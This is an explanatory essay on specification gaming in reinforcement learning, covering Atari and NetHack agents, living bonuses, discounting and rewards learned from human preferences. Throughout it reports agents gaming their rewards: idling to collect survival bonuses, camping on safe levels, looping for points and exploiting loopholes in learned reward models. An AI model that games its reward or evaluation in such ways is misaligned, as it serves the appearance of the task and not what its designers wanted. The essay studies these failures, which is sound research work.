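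The Q\*bert exploit comes from a bug, so reading the scoring rules would not have revealed that jumping around a finished level could earn a million points. The simple scoring in Breakout and Space Invaders makes scoring loops unlikely, but those games could also contain bugs that no agent has found.

Bowling fits neither part of the explanation. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent learned to avoid strikes and spares and knock pins down one by one. By their account, the best human play is ten strikes in a row, which brings one large reward of 300 points. Clipping reduces that reward to 1, so the agent gains more from many small rewards. The researchers introduced this flaw when they altered the original score.

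In Tennis, an agent can lose points by trying to play. A beginner loses far more points than it wins, so Toromanoff and colleagues' agents learned not to serve at all. Breakout and Space Invaders don't deduct points for mistakes, so a bad player still scores at least as much as an idle one, which gives a learning agent an incentive to keep playing.

### Camping in NetHack

Points can also distract from the goal in much larger games. In NetHack, a text-based game first released in 1987, the player descends through about 50 dungeon levels to retrieve an amulet and bring it back to the surface. Doing this, called *ascension*, is so rare that an agent rewarded only for it would have no usable signal to learn from. Researchers commonly use the game's score instead, which rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and descending.

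*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition that ranked entries by their number of ascensions (wins) and then by their median score. No entry ascended, so the median score decided the ranking. The organisers had some reason to trust it, because the average score in a sample of 20,000 winning games by people was 6.98 million. But a player can ascend with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts deliberately try to win with a low score.

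Many entries pursued points instead of getting deeper into the dungeon. Some stayed on the top levels, where the monsters are less dangerous. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents "learned to 'camp'" there, but people were gaming the competition's measure at least partly by design. Hambro and colleagues say that teams intentionally kept their agents on these levels. The top three entries were hand-written programs. The best entry in the neural-network category also shows signs of staying on the first level. It used a trained network for fighting, but hand-written rules decided when to fight, eat or explore.

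The competition made entries play every type of character, including weak ones such as the Tourist and the Healer, and ranked them on their median game. This gave them good reason to keep weak characters alive near the surface, which raised the median. A few very high scores did not, even though one in 20 of the winning program's Valkyries, a strong type, scored above 30,000. The exploit depended as much on the choice of the median as on a supply of monsters near the surface.

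A character that camps runs out of food because it doesn't explore, and Hambro and colleagues think that this contributed to the many deaths by starvation. The winning median was 5,300 points, only just above what NetHack players consider a beginner's score.

Later researchers measured progress differently. *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark for language models that play games, uses records of human games to estimate a player's chance of winning after reaching a given dungeon level or experience level. The higher of the two estimates is the agent's progress. This gives much less credit for idly collecting points, although an agent can still make some progress by gaining experience near the surface. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still rewards the agent for increases in the NetHack score, which remains useful for training because it gives frequent feedback, but uses BALROG's estimate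 as its main measure of progress.

### The objection that a high score is the aim

The agents in these games may not have done anything wrong. The aim of an arcade game is to get a high score, and people who set world records on Atari games play for hours to get one. The CoastRunners agent outscored human players under the game's own rules. If a person had found the lagoon, other players might have admired and copied them.

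Chrabaszcz and colleagues took a similar view of Q\*bert. They were testing whether a simple evolution strategy could compete with more complex algorithms, and they listed finding the exploits among their paper's contributions.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that the purpose of the experiment decides what counts as a failure, which explains why the two cases differ. OpenAI had included CoastRunners to measure racing performance, and it could learn very little about that from an agent that circles in a lagoon. The NetHack organisers had made their purpose explicit by ranking ascensions above points, and they concluded that future competitions needed a better measure.

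This reply is convincing, but it makes specification gaming harder to identify from behaviour alone. OpenAI's assumption about finishing the race was informal, and the agent's behaviour exposed it. A researcher who dislikes a result could always claim afterwards to have wanted something else. The claim is more credible when independent evidence supports it, such as CoastRunners' place in a benchmark for racing, or when nearly everyone who plays the game understands its goal the same way.

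The objection also doesn't apply to the Bank Heist agent, which did badly both by the game's score and by any broader idea of good play. Under Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' definition, behaviour must score highly on the evaluation function to count as specification gaming. If that function is the game score, the agent's loop doesn't count and is just a failure to learn. The loop could count if the function is the clipped and discounted return used in training, since staying in the loop may have been the best way to maximise that return.

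## What does an agent learn when it is rewarded for staying alive?

An agent rewarded only for staying alive learns to play a game if it has to play to survive, but it has no reason to play if it can survive by waiting. In Space Invaders, an idle player gets killed, so a survival reward produces reasonable play. In Breakout, a player can survive forever by never serving the ball. Agents have still learned to play Breakout from a survival reward alone. The most likely explanation is that the training software served the ball for them.

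### Why episode length is tempting

A program can count the steps in an episode even when the task has no score, and better players usually last longer. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) reports average score and episode length for four copies of a PPO agent, saved at different stages of training on the score. In Breakout, the earliest copy averaged 1.9 points and lasted 203 steps, while the latest averaged 41.2 points and lasted 1,021. In Space Invaders, the average game grew from 550 steps to 848 as the score rose from 195 to 598, although the third copy lasted 22 steps longer than the fourth and scored less. Despite that exception, the two measures match closely enough that episode length looks like a decent substitute for skill.

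The simplest way to reward longer episodes is a *living bonus*, a fixed positive reward for every step that the episode continues. Designers sometimes add one on purpose, for example to keep a walking robot upright, but they can also add one by accident if their reward function is slightly above zero on every frame.

### The live-long experiment

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, worried that their agents might have scored well only because they were rewarded for staying alive. Their method, D-REX, learns a reward function from demonstrations of mediocre play. Before training an agent, they passed the learned reward through a sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so the agent received a positive reward at every step.

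To check, they trained "live-long" agents that received +1 at every step, whatever happened. The rest of the set-up was the same: PPO with default settings and 50 million frames of training, with the best of three runs reported. Average game scores for five of the seven games were:

| Game | Demonstrations | Live-long agent | D-REX agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 34.5 | 68.9 | 94.7 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 624 | 1,122.5 |
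| Enduro | 85.5 | 0 | 247.9 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 1 | 801 |
| Pong | 3.7 | −5.3 | −9.5 |

In Breakout, the live-long agent scored about twice as much as the expert human in the DQN studies, without receiving a reward for breaking bricks. Its score was still far below the 401 points that DQN averaged when it trained on the score. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) also reports that a reward of +1 per step is enough for a high score in Breakout. The live-long agent did worse in Space Invaders, where it scored well under half of the human player's 1,652 points in the 2015 DQN study.

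In Seaquest and the racing game Enduro, the live-long agent learned almost nothing. Brown and colleagues explain that in both games a player can make the episode last arbitrarily long by doing nothing. The later measurements support this for Seaquest, where an idle player survived for 99,994 steps, until the emulator timed out.

They don't support it for Enduro. An idle car lasted 3,322 steps, and two trained policies that averaged 7 and 26 points lasted within one step of that. A policy that scored 145 points lasted only 67 steps longer than the idle car. A living bonus therefore gives the agent almost no extra reward for learning to overtake until it is already fairly good at it. In Seaquest, the bonus favours doing nothing.

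Pong was the only game in which the live-long agent beat the D-REX agent, and it still lost to its Pong opponent on average. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so an agent can prolong it by keeping rallies long and the score close. A quick 21 to 0 win would earn a much smaller living bonus than a narrow loss.

### How large a bonus makes idling pay

In practice a designer is more likely to add a living bonus to the score than to replace the score with it. The reward for a whole game is then

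$$\text{score} + b \times \text{steps}$$

where $b$ is the bonus per step. If an idle policy lasts longer than a playing one, it earns more whenever

$$b > \frac{\text{score}_{\text{play}} - \text{score}_{\text{idle}}}{\text{steps}_{\text{idle}} - \text{steps}_{\text{play}}}$$

For Breakout, take the agent that averaged 41.2 points in 1,020.8 steps. Brown and colleagues' 2020 paper, which uses these policies to test a learned reward, also lists a no-op policy that never released the ball and scored 0 in 7,000 steps. The break-even bonus is

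$$b = \frac{41.2 - 0}{7{,}000 - 1{,}020.8} \approx 0.0069$$

In Breakout, an agent that plays the game scores about 0.04 points per step, so a survival bonus of a sixth of that per step is enough to make it better never to serve the ball.

The 7,000 steps are not a natural limit, because the frozen game never ends on its own, so the break-even bonus depends on when somebody stops it. If the idle game ran for 99,994 steps, as one did in Seaquest, the break-even bonus would fall to about 0.0004. With no time limit and no discounting, any positive bonus would make idling better than playing.

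For Space Invaders, the same paper supplies games that one of the researchers played by hand in a deliberate style. In one, the player fired rapidly without dodging and scored 210 points in 638 steps. In another, the player hid behind a shield without shooting and lasted 938 steps for no points. The break-even bonus is

$$b = \frac{210 - 0}{938 - 638} = 0.7$$

The two figures aren't directly comparable, since an alien is worth more points than most bricks, but the gap is still large relative to the player's score. The firing player scores about 0.33 points per step, so the bonus per step would have to be more than twice that before hiding earned more reward than firing.

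Hiding also looks good only because the firing player made no attempt to survive. When the same researcher tried to play well, he or she scored 515 points in 1,225 steps, which is more points and a longer life than hiding achieved. No positive bonus for survival would make hiding better than that. Doing nothing is worse still, since an idle cannon died after 504 steps, sooner than the player who stood in the open and fired.

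The safest action in Breakout is never to serve, because the ball isn't in play until the player serves it. In Space Invaders, the aliens attack whether or not the player acts, so players who shoot survive longest.

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) used score plus a living bonus as a baseline on 15 Atari games. The researchers tried bonuses of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on Amidar and Ms. Pac-Man, then used the best value, 0.01, on every game. They therefore chose the bonus using two games where idling is dangerous, because enemies chase the player. A bonus of 0.01 is small for Space Invaders but above the Breakout break-even of 0.0069, though this comparison is rough because clipping the score would change what a point is worth. The researchers expected the bonus to be a strong competitor because most Atari games are shooting games, but their own method, in which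 the agent learns an extra reward for itself, beat it on every game except Space Invaders and Asterix.

### What discounting does to the bonus

The calculation so far counts a step at the end of the game as much as one at the start. Agents usually train on the discounted return, and with a discount factor of 0.99, which Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, call a standard value, the bonus works quite differently. An agent that will survive for $T$ more steps expects a living bonus of

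$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k b = \frac{b}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^T \frac{b}{1-\gamma} = 100b - 0.99^T \times 100b$$

The first term is the same for every policy, so it can't affect what the agent learns. The incentive comes entirely from the second term, a penalty of $100b$ at death, discounted by how far away death is. Giving an agent a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive is therefore equivalent to giving it no reward for survival and a penalty of 100 when it dies.

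The penalty for dying matters only when death is close. Dying in 10 steps lowers the agent's return by about $90b$, and dying in 100 steps lowers it by about $37b$. The reduction is $0.7b$ at 500 steps and about $0.004b$ at 1,000 steps, which is too small to affect anything.

Now repeat the Breakout comparison from the start of the game, assuming that the 41.2 points arrive evenly. The discounted score is worth about 4.04. The idle policy's advantage in living bonus is

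$$100b\,(0.99^{1{,}020.8} - 0.99^{7{,}000}) \approx 0.0035b$$

so the break-even bonus is $4.04 / 0.0035$, or about 1,150 points per step. Without discounting it was 0.0069. From where the agent stands at the start, both policies survive into a future that it barely values, and the points decide the matter.

Discounting protects the designer less when training episodes end at each lost life, as they do for many Atari agents. Five balls in 1,020.8 steps is about 204 steps per ball, so the penalty is only about 204 steps away, and the same calculation gives a break-even bonus of about 0.27. The protection also depends on how well the agent plays. The weakest of the four saved agents kept each ball for about 40 steps, so discounting left two-thirds of the full penalty in place when it served. At the start of training, an agent therefore has a much stronger reason not to serve the ball than it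 does after learning to play well.

For the live-long agent, whose reward didn't include game points, idling on the frozen screen would have been the best policy at any discount factor. Discounting can explain why a skilled agent might be nearly indifferent between idling and playing, but not how a beginner rewarded with +1 per step reached 69 points.

### Whether the software served the ball

The likely answer is in the code between the game and the agent. Brown and colleagues used OpenAI Baselines. Its descendant, Stable-Baselines3, contains the wrapper, called FireResetEnv, that presses FIRE for the agent each time the environment resets, before the agent's first turn.

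Another wrapper, EpisodicLifeEnv, ends the training episode whenever the agent loses a life but restarts the game only when no lives remain, according to Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers*. With the wrappers in their usual order, a lost life counts as a reset, so the software serves the next ball too. *Atari*, the documentation for the fast simulator EnvPool, lists both wrappers and cites OpenAI Baselines for their order.

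With these wrappers on, the screen never stays frozen long enough for a Breakout agent to exploit it. The ball is already moving, and an agent that stands still usually loses it within seconds, which ends the episode and the +1 rewards. This makes Breakout more like Space Invaders, because the agent can stay alive only by returning the ball, and a returned ball breaks bricks.

Brown and colleagues state that they used the default Baselines wrappers in 2020. If the live-long agents of 2019 trained with the same defaults, that would explain their Breakout result. But also in 2019, early versions of D-REX's learned reward sometimes gave the agent a small positive reward just for staying alive, and Brown and colleagues found that the agent would sometimes stay at the start screen collecting it "rather than play the game". They fixed this by adding recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking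 them last. They don't name the games, but at least one evidently had a start screen that the agent could stay on during training, which complicates the explanation.

In Beam Rider, a shooting game also used in the live-long experiment, an idle player survives until the emulator times out, as in Seaquest. Yet the live-long agent scored 5,584 points, compared with 1,524 for the demonstrations. An agent therefore may not find a safe way to idle within 50 million frames, even when one exists. Training the Breakout agent with and without the firing wrapper would show how many of its 69 points are due to the wrapper.

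Serving the ball automatically removes only one way of idling. An agent rewarded for staying alive can earn the maximum by keeping the ball on a repeating path that never hits a brick, and it gets no reward for breaking the last brick. A designer who wants the wall cleared would still need to reward clearing it.

### A cost for every step

If a living bonus encourages waiting, a designer could penalize the agent for each step instead. By the same algebra, with a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of $c$ per step is equivalent to a reward of $100c$ for ending the episode, which is worth more the sooner the agent collects it. This suits a task that ends in success, such as getting out of a maze, but most episodes of an Atari game end in death, so the penalty would give the agent a reason to die sooner.

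A small cost would help in Breakout. At 0.01 per step and without discounting, the agent with 41.2 points comes out at about 31, and 7,000 idle steps come out at −70. But if the cost is too high, the agent does better by losing its balls quickly. The weakest saved agent, with 1.9 points in 203 steps, overtakes the strongest once the cost passes about 0.048 per step. Space Invaders makes suicide easier still. In another of the hand-played games, the player steered into enemy fire and was dead after 266 steps. Compared with the good game of 515 points in 1,225 steps, dying like this pays once the cost exceeds

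$$\frac{515 - 0}{1{,}225 - 266} \approx 0.54$$

per step. Burda and colleagues note the same tendency, that an agent with negative rewards will try to end the episode as fast as it can.

Kostrikov and colleagues found both problems in *imitation learning*, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. In the method they studied, a second network, called the discriminator, gives each of the agent's steps a score $D$ from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembles the expert's, and a higher score brings a higher reward. Researchers commonly used one of two reward formulas, neither of which was meant to influence how long an episode lasts. The formula $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative, so it contains a living bonus, while $\log D$ is never positive, so it contains a penalty per step.

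They show the effect of the positive formula in a task with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. The ideal discriminator gives 0.3 for the first move and 0.477 for the second. Suppose that an agent goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. The backward move earns roughly nothing, because the expert never makes it, but the agent gets to repeat the first move:

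$$0.3 + 0.99 \times 0.477 \approx 0.77 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.3 + 0 + 0.99^2 \times 0.3 + 0.99^3 \times 0.477 \approx 1.06$$

The detour earns more reward than copying the expert exactly. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this *survival bias* and analyses it for a discriminator that never makes a mistake, so a more accurate discriminator would not remove the bias.

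The bias also appeared in practice. A simulated robot arm had to reach a block in as few frames as possible, and with the positive reward it failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. The bias helped in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. Kostrikov and colleagues left the discriminator untrained, so that it gave the same positive reward for every step, and the agent scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, without seeing any demonstrations. A robot that only balanced on the spot would score about the same, because the standard Hopper score includes 1 point for each step upright and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps.

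Kostrikov and colleagues traced the problem to how the usual code handles the end of an episode. It implicitly assigns zero reward to everything afterwards, so positive rewards give the agent a reason to keep the episode going, and negative rewards give it a reason to end the episode early. They had the discriminator learn a reward for the finished state as well. If the expert finishes the task, the finished state then counts as expert behaviour and earns its own reward, so the agent has no reason to delay. With this change, the robot arm learned the task quickly.

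### Curiosity without a survival signal

A reward of +1 at every step contains no information about the game, so the live-long agent learned only because the rewards stopped when it died. If the rewards continued after death into the next game, every policy would have a return of 100 at a discount factor of 0.99, and the agent would have nothing to learn from. *Anti-Concentrated Confidence Bonuses for Scalable Exploration* (2021), which trains agents with returns that continue across games, points out that constant rewards will not produce good play in this setting, even in games where surviving and playing well are the same thing.

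Burda and colleagues wanted to know what an agent could learn from curiosity alone. They removed the signal for the end of an episode because it "can often leak information about the true reward function". Death then became an ordinary transition to the start of a new game.

The agent's reward was based on surprise, measured as the prediction error of a second network. This network predicted a compressed form of the next screen from the current screen and the agent's action, and a larger error gave a larger reward. The researchers used the game score only to grade the agents afterwards.

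The curious agents learned to play Breakout anyway. Burda and colleagues explain that each broken brick leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict and so earns more reward. Running out of lives brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen often enough to predict easily. The agent therefore avoids dying, and it collects points as a by-product. By the same reasoning, a frozen screen should earn the least reward, since nothing on it changes, so curiosity would give the agent a reason to serve the ball, unlike a bonus for staying alive.

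In 75 per cent of the 48 Atari games, agents with one version of the curiosity reward scored higher than agents playing at random. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers deliberately lead players towards new things, so that finding something new tends to earn points. But in games such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

In another experiment, curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong. Neither agent was rewarded for winning, and the rallies grew longer until the emulator broke down and began cycling through background colours.

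Rewarding an agent for curiosity can cause a problem similar to the frozen screen. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. The agent could never predict the next picture, so it could keep earning reward for surprise by changing channels instead of exploring. This drastically slowed learning to reach the goal, although some agents eventually reached it.

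## Does a reward learned from human preferences tell skill from survival?

A reward learned from human preferences can often distinguish skill from survival when the stretches of play being compared are equally long. It can fail badly when one game lasts much longer than another, because a small positive value at every step adds up. In tests on Breakout, one learned reward gave a higher total to a player that never served the ball than to four players that did.

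Researchers learn rewards from human preferences because many tasks have no built-in score. Someone who can't write a formula for good play may still be able to watch two games and pick the better one. A program fits a reward function to many such choices, and an agent then trains on that function. Atari games are useful for testing this method because researchers can hide the score from the agent and later use it to check the result.

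### From comparisons to a reward

The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise comparisons. Let $R(\tau)$ be the sum of the learned rewards over a stretch of play $\tau$. The model sets the probability that a person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ at

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)} + e^{R(\tau_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2))}}$$

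The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. Equal totals give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives about 95 per cent. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other. The program adjusts the reward function to make the choices that people made as likely as possible.

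The trouble is that a reward function can predict people's choices without rewarding what they cared about. Suppose it gives the same value $c$ at every step. If the two games last $T_1$ and $T_2$ steps, the difference between their totals is

$$R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2) = c\,(T_1 - T_2)$$

so the longer game wins whenever $c$ is positive. The scores of the four saved Breakout agents in the previous section rose with the average length of their games, from 203 steps to 1,021. With $c = 0.01$, the strongest agent's game comes out 8.2 ahead of the weakest agent's, and the model gives a 99.97 per cent chance that a person would prefer it. A pure living bonus reproduces the whole ranking without any information about bricks.

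If the two clips are equally long, $c$ drops out of the formula, so comparing them neither encourages nor discourages learning a living bonus.

### Twelve ranked games

Brown and colleagues tested for this problem in their 2020 paper, which introduced Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX). For each game, the method learns a reward function from 12 demonstrations ranked from worst to best, which make 66 pairs. The demonstrations came from a PPO agent at different stages of training, and the researchers ranked them by game score as a stand-in for a person's judgement. They masked the score and the number of lives on the screen so that the reward function couldn't depend directly on them. The best demonstration scored 32 points in Breakout and 600 in Space Invaders.

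A neural network compressed four successive frames into 64 numbers, called features. The researchers trained this network partly on the rankings and partly on side tasks, such as predicting the next features or estimating how many steps separate two moments in a game. They then froze the network and made the reward a weighted sum of the features, leaving only the weights to learn.

Many sets of weights fit 66 comparisons about equally well, so Bayesian REX samples 200,000 rather than picking the best one. Sets that explain the rankings better turn up more often. A policy's *predicted return* is its average total reward across the resulting distribution of reward functions. Brown and colleagues also report the 5th percentile, the total that a policy reaches or beats under 95 per cent of the sampled reward functions. If this figure is very low, the policy may be terrible under some reward functions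 that fit the rankings, even if its predicted return is high.

The sampling is fast because the program doesn't have to solve the game for each candidate reward. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), an earlier version of the work, reports that sampling 100,000 reward functions took about five minutes on a laptop. The standard Bayesian method needed more than ten hours of training to produce one.

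The researchers excluded any weights that gave the lowest-ranked demonstration a negative total. This biases the method towards a living bonus, because a reward function that penalizes every step could never appear in the sample.

Agents trained on the learned reward played well. In Breakout they averaged about 390 points, twelve times the score of the best demonstration. In Space Invaders they averaged 961 or 1,119 points, depending on which of two versions of the reward they trained on.

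### The idle player in Breakout

A good final score doesn't show how the learned reward would rate bad play that the agent never tried. Longer games tended to be better, so Brown and colleagues suspected that a small positive reward per step would give long, useless games a high rating. They checked this with the no-op policy, which does nothing.

| Breakout policy | Score | Steps | Predicted return | 5th percentile | Predicted return after two more ranked runs |
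|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved agent, weakest | 1.9 | 203 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Saved agent, second weakest | 15.8 | 608 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| Saved agent, second strongest | 27.7 | 849 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 18.3 |
| Saved agent, strongest | 41.2 | 1,021 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 |
| Agent trained on the learned reward | 401.0 | 8,780 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 |
| No-op | 0 | 7,000 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 |

The idle player scored nothing and had a predicted return of 41.2, about three times that of the strongest saved agent. (By coincidence, 41.2 is also that agent's real score.)

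The idle player earned about 0.006 per step and the strongest saved agent about 0.014, so the learned reward favoured playing over idling at any given moment. The idle player's total was higher because it collected reward for almost seven times as long.

This may be why training on the same reward didn't produce idle agents. With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady reward of 0.006 per step adds up to about 0.6 over a long game, and 0.014 per step to about 1.4, so serving the ball is the better policy. The software may also have served the ball for these agents, as it probably did for the live-long agents.

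The 5th percentile was meant to help expose policies like this one. It worked in Beam Rider, where an idle player lasted 99,994 steps and had a higher predicted return than the strongest saved agent (102.5 against 57.6), but a 5th percentile of −1,557. It was much less useful in Breakout. The idle player's 5th percentile there was 1.0, below the figures for three saved agents but above the weakest agent's 0.5. It was also far above the −370.2 of the agent that scored 401, so anyone choosing between those two by this measure would have kept the idle player.

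Brown and colleagues attribute the −370.2 to the lack of any demonstration that reached the top layers of bricks. The rankings therefore did not rule out that a player should hit only the lower layers. The measure failed altogether in Seaquest, where the idle player's 5th percentile was 842.5 and no saved agent's was above 25.4.

The researchers then added two games to the Breakout ranking, one by the 401-point agent above the original 12 demonstrations and one by the idle player below them. The idle player's predicted return fell to −5.0, and the 5th percentile of the 401-point agent's predicted return rose to 289.1.

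The formula shows why so few runs can have such a large effect. With a reward of 0.01 per step, an idle game of 7,000 steps earns about 60 more than a game of 1,021 steps. Under the model, the chance that a person prefers the shorter game is then about 1 in $10^{26}$, so a ranking that places the idle game last practically eliminates that reward function. In Seaquest, a single idle run of 3,000 steps was enough. However, somebody has to think of the exploit, or see it happen, before ranking it.

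The paper is inconsistent about how long the idle Breakout player lasted. The table with these results gives 7,000 steps, but two later tables give 99,994, the emulator's limit. The difference affects the conclusion because, at the same predicted reward per step, 99,994 steps would give the idle player a predicted return of about 589, six times the predicted return of the agent that scored 401.

For comparison, Brown and colleagues also estimated uncertainty with *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network. The resulting Breakout reward was very close to a pure living bonus, at between 0.051 and 0.061 per step for every policy, including the idle one. An agent trained on it averaged 52.6 points, not far from the 69 points of the live-long agent, which received +1 at every step. Another alternative, which combined five separately trained networks, instead gave long games such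 low totals that the 401-point agent came out far below an agent with 1.8 points.

### Hiding and missing in Space Invaders

In Space Invaders, where an idle player soon dies, the no-op policy did badly under the learned reward. Its predicted return was 18.8, while the saved agents had between 45.1 and 150.5. (The table's caption describes the idle player's prediction as high, which its own numbers contradict.)

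The hand-played games from the previous section were a harder test. There were eight, each in a different style.

| Style of play | Score | Steps | Predicted return, whole game | Predicted return, first 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play as well as possible | 515 | 1,225 | 198.3 | 47.8 |
| Hide behind a shield without shooting | 0 | 938 | 83.0 | 32.4 |
| Dodge, and miss on purpose | 0 | 867 | 66.0 | 30.0 |
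| Shoot only two columns of aliens | 315 | 728 | 56.2 | 34.6 |
| Shoot the player's own shields | 80 | 712 | 47.0 | 33.0 |
| Dodge without shooting | 0 | 722 | 45.1 | 31.3 |
| Fire rapidly without dodging | 210 | 638 | 44.3 | 40.9 |
| Steer into enemy fire | 0 | 266 | 0.5 | |

The good game had the highest predicted return, but hiding and missing on purpose, which scored nothing, ranked above the games that scored 315 and 210 points. Sorting the games by predicted return gives the same order as sorting them by length, except that two neighbours, at 712 and 722 steps, change places. Ranking by the 5th percentile didn't help either, since hiding and missing still came ahead of the same two games.

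Brown and colleagues then looked at only the first 600 steps of each game. The three highest-scoring games now took the top three places. The 210-point game still ranked above the 315-point one, which was barely ahead of the game in which the player shot the shields. The table repeats the whole-game scores, so it doesn't show how many points each player had after 600 steps. Its caption gives the cut-off as 6,000 steps, but the 600 in the text must be right, since no game lasted longer than 1,225.

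The last two columns also show that the learned reward per step rose as a game went on. The hiding player received 32.4 in the first 600 steps, or 0.054 per step, and another 50.6 in the remaining 338, or 0.15 per step, without shooting anything. A likely reason is that only the better demonstrations lasted that long, so any screen typical of late play became associated with good players. The researchers observed something similar in Breakout, where many of the features changed steadily during a game and so tracked elapsed time.

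Hand-played games in Beam Rider and Enduro support the idea that game length was the main problem. Each set had four games of equal length, and no game received a higher predicted return than one with a better score. In one Beam Rider game, the player moved and fired constantly while trying not to hit anything, and this game still received a lower predicted return than an honest but poor attempt.

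Cutting games to the same length tests a reward but doesn't fix it, because an agent in training can still earn more by surviving longer.

### The exploit that training found

Brown and colleagues made the idle Breakout player and the hiding Space Invaders player as tests; neither was a policy that an agent learned. Dharna and colleagues make a related distinction in their collection of anecdotes. They mostly leave out staged tests of whether a model will threaten or manipulate people, and concentrate on behaviour that emerged while researchers were studying something else. Researchers can use a staged test to show that a reward has a loophole, but not how likely an agent is to find it.

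The exploit that training found in the Bayesian REX work was in Beam Rider. An agent trained on an earlier version of the learned reward, which lacked some of the side tasks, learned to press left and right repeatedly. This kept its ship between two of the enemies' firing lanes, where it could survive for a very long time.

Brown and colleagues took the first 2,000 steps of play by this agent and two others and rated them with the finished reward:

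| Beam Rider agent | Score | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the game score | 2,135.2 | 36.7 |
| Trained on the finished learned reward | 649.4 | 68.1 |
| Exploiting the earlier learned reward | 2.2 | 28.8 |

The exploit ranked last, as it should have, but this test was easier than it looks because stopping at 2,000 steps removed the exploit's main advantage, long survival. The other two results are more worrying because the agent trained on the learned reward scored less than a third as many points as the agent trained on the score, yet its predicted return was nearly twice as high. Episode length can't explain this difference. The agent had learned to maximise the same reward that was used to evaluate it, and had evidently found ways to raise that reward without raising the score.

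### Short clips and hidden endings

Bayesian REX needs no further human input once it has its ranking. A better-known method, described by Christiano, Leike and colleagues in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), collects human comparisons throughout training. While an agent played the game, people compared short clips of its play, and a program fitted a reward predictor to their choices. The predictor supplied the agent's reward. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), which introduced the predecessor of Bayesian REX, criticises this method for needing thousands of labels and constant human supervision.

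The raters were contractors who first played the game for five minutes. They then saw pairs of clips, each 25 steps (about 1.7 seconds) long, and chose the better one, called a tie or said they couldn't tell. The instructions for Breakout were to look for hitting the ball, breaking blocks and not letting the ball fall. Under the Space Invaders instructions, shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was "very bad". Raters had to judge only what happened in the clip, regardless of how many lives the agent had left.

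Because the clips were equally long, comparing them gave no information about a living bonus, a fixed reward for each step the agent survives. Christiano and colleagues set this constant by convention, shifting the predicted rewards to average zero.

With ordinary episodes, this arbitrary choice could have introduced a bonus or penalty for each step the agent survived. But the researchers didn't signal to the agent when it lost a life or when the game ended and restarted, so all its play formed one continuous episode, in which adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

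Christiano and colleagues hid the endings for the reason that Burda and colleagues later gave, which is that they leak information about the task. The agent had to learn from the raters that dying was bad. When the researchers generated comparisons from the game score instead of asking people, they added a penalty at the end of each game, except in Pong. (Their list of Atari settings muddies the picture, because it also includes the usual rule that ends an episode at each lost life.)

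With comparisons generated from the score, the agent often got past the first level of Space Invaders, and it reached about 20 points in Breakout, or 50 with enough labels. In both games it did worse than an agent trained directly on the score. Across the seven games, human comparisons generally did about as well as generated ones or slightly worse.

In Enduro, the agent learned better from human feedback than from the score. The raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking a car, so the agent got useful feedback before it could overtake one. The method is attractive mainly because it also works for tasks without a score. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward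 function for the same task, and the resulting flip was less elegant.

Under their instructions, raters comparing Breakout clips should prefer a breaking brick to an idle player's frozen screen, and the frozen screen to a missed ball. A competent player would therefore earn more reward than an idle one, but a beginner who misses most balls might not. Christiano and colleagues don't report any agent that avoided serving.

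### Rewards that stop learning

In one Pong experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the human comparisons of clips at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so rallies repeated the same sequence of shots indefinitely. The early clips showed only a beginner's play, so the predictor learned only part of the true reward. As the agent improved, it reached situations that no comparison covered.

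Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, examined this problem in nine games, including Breakout. They left out Space Invaders because they had no demonstrations for it. In their main method, the agent first imitated an expert, then trained on a reward predictor that kept receiving new comparisons, up to 6,800 in all. Most of the comparisons came from the game score.

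The researchers took the predictor from a successful run, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, although starting with a good predictor should have made learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward climbed while the real score collapsed.

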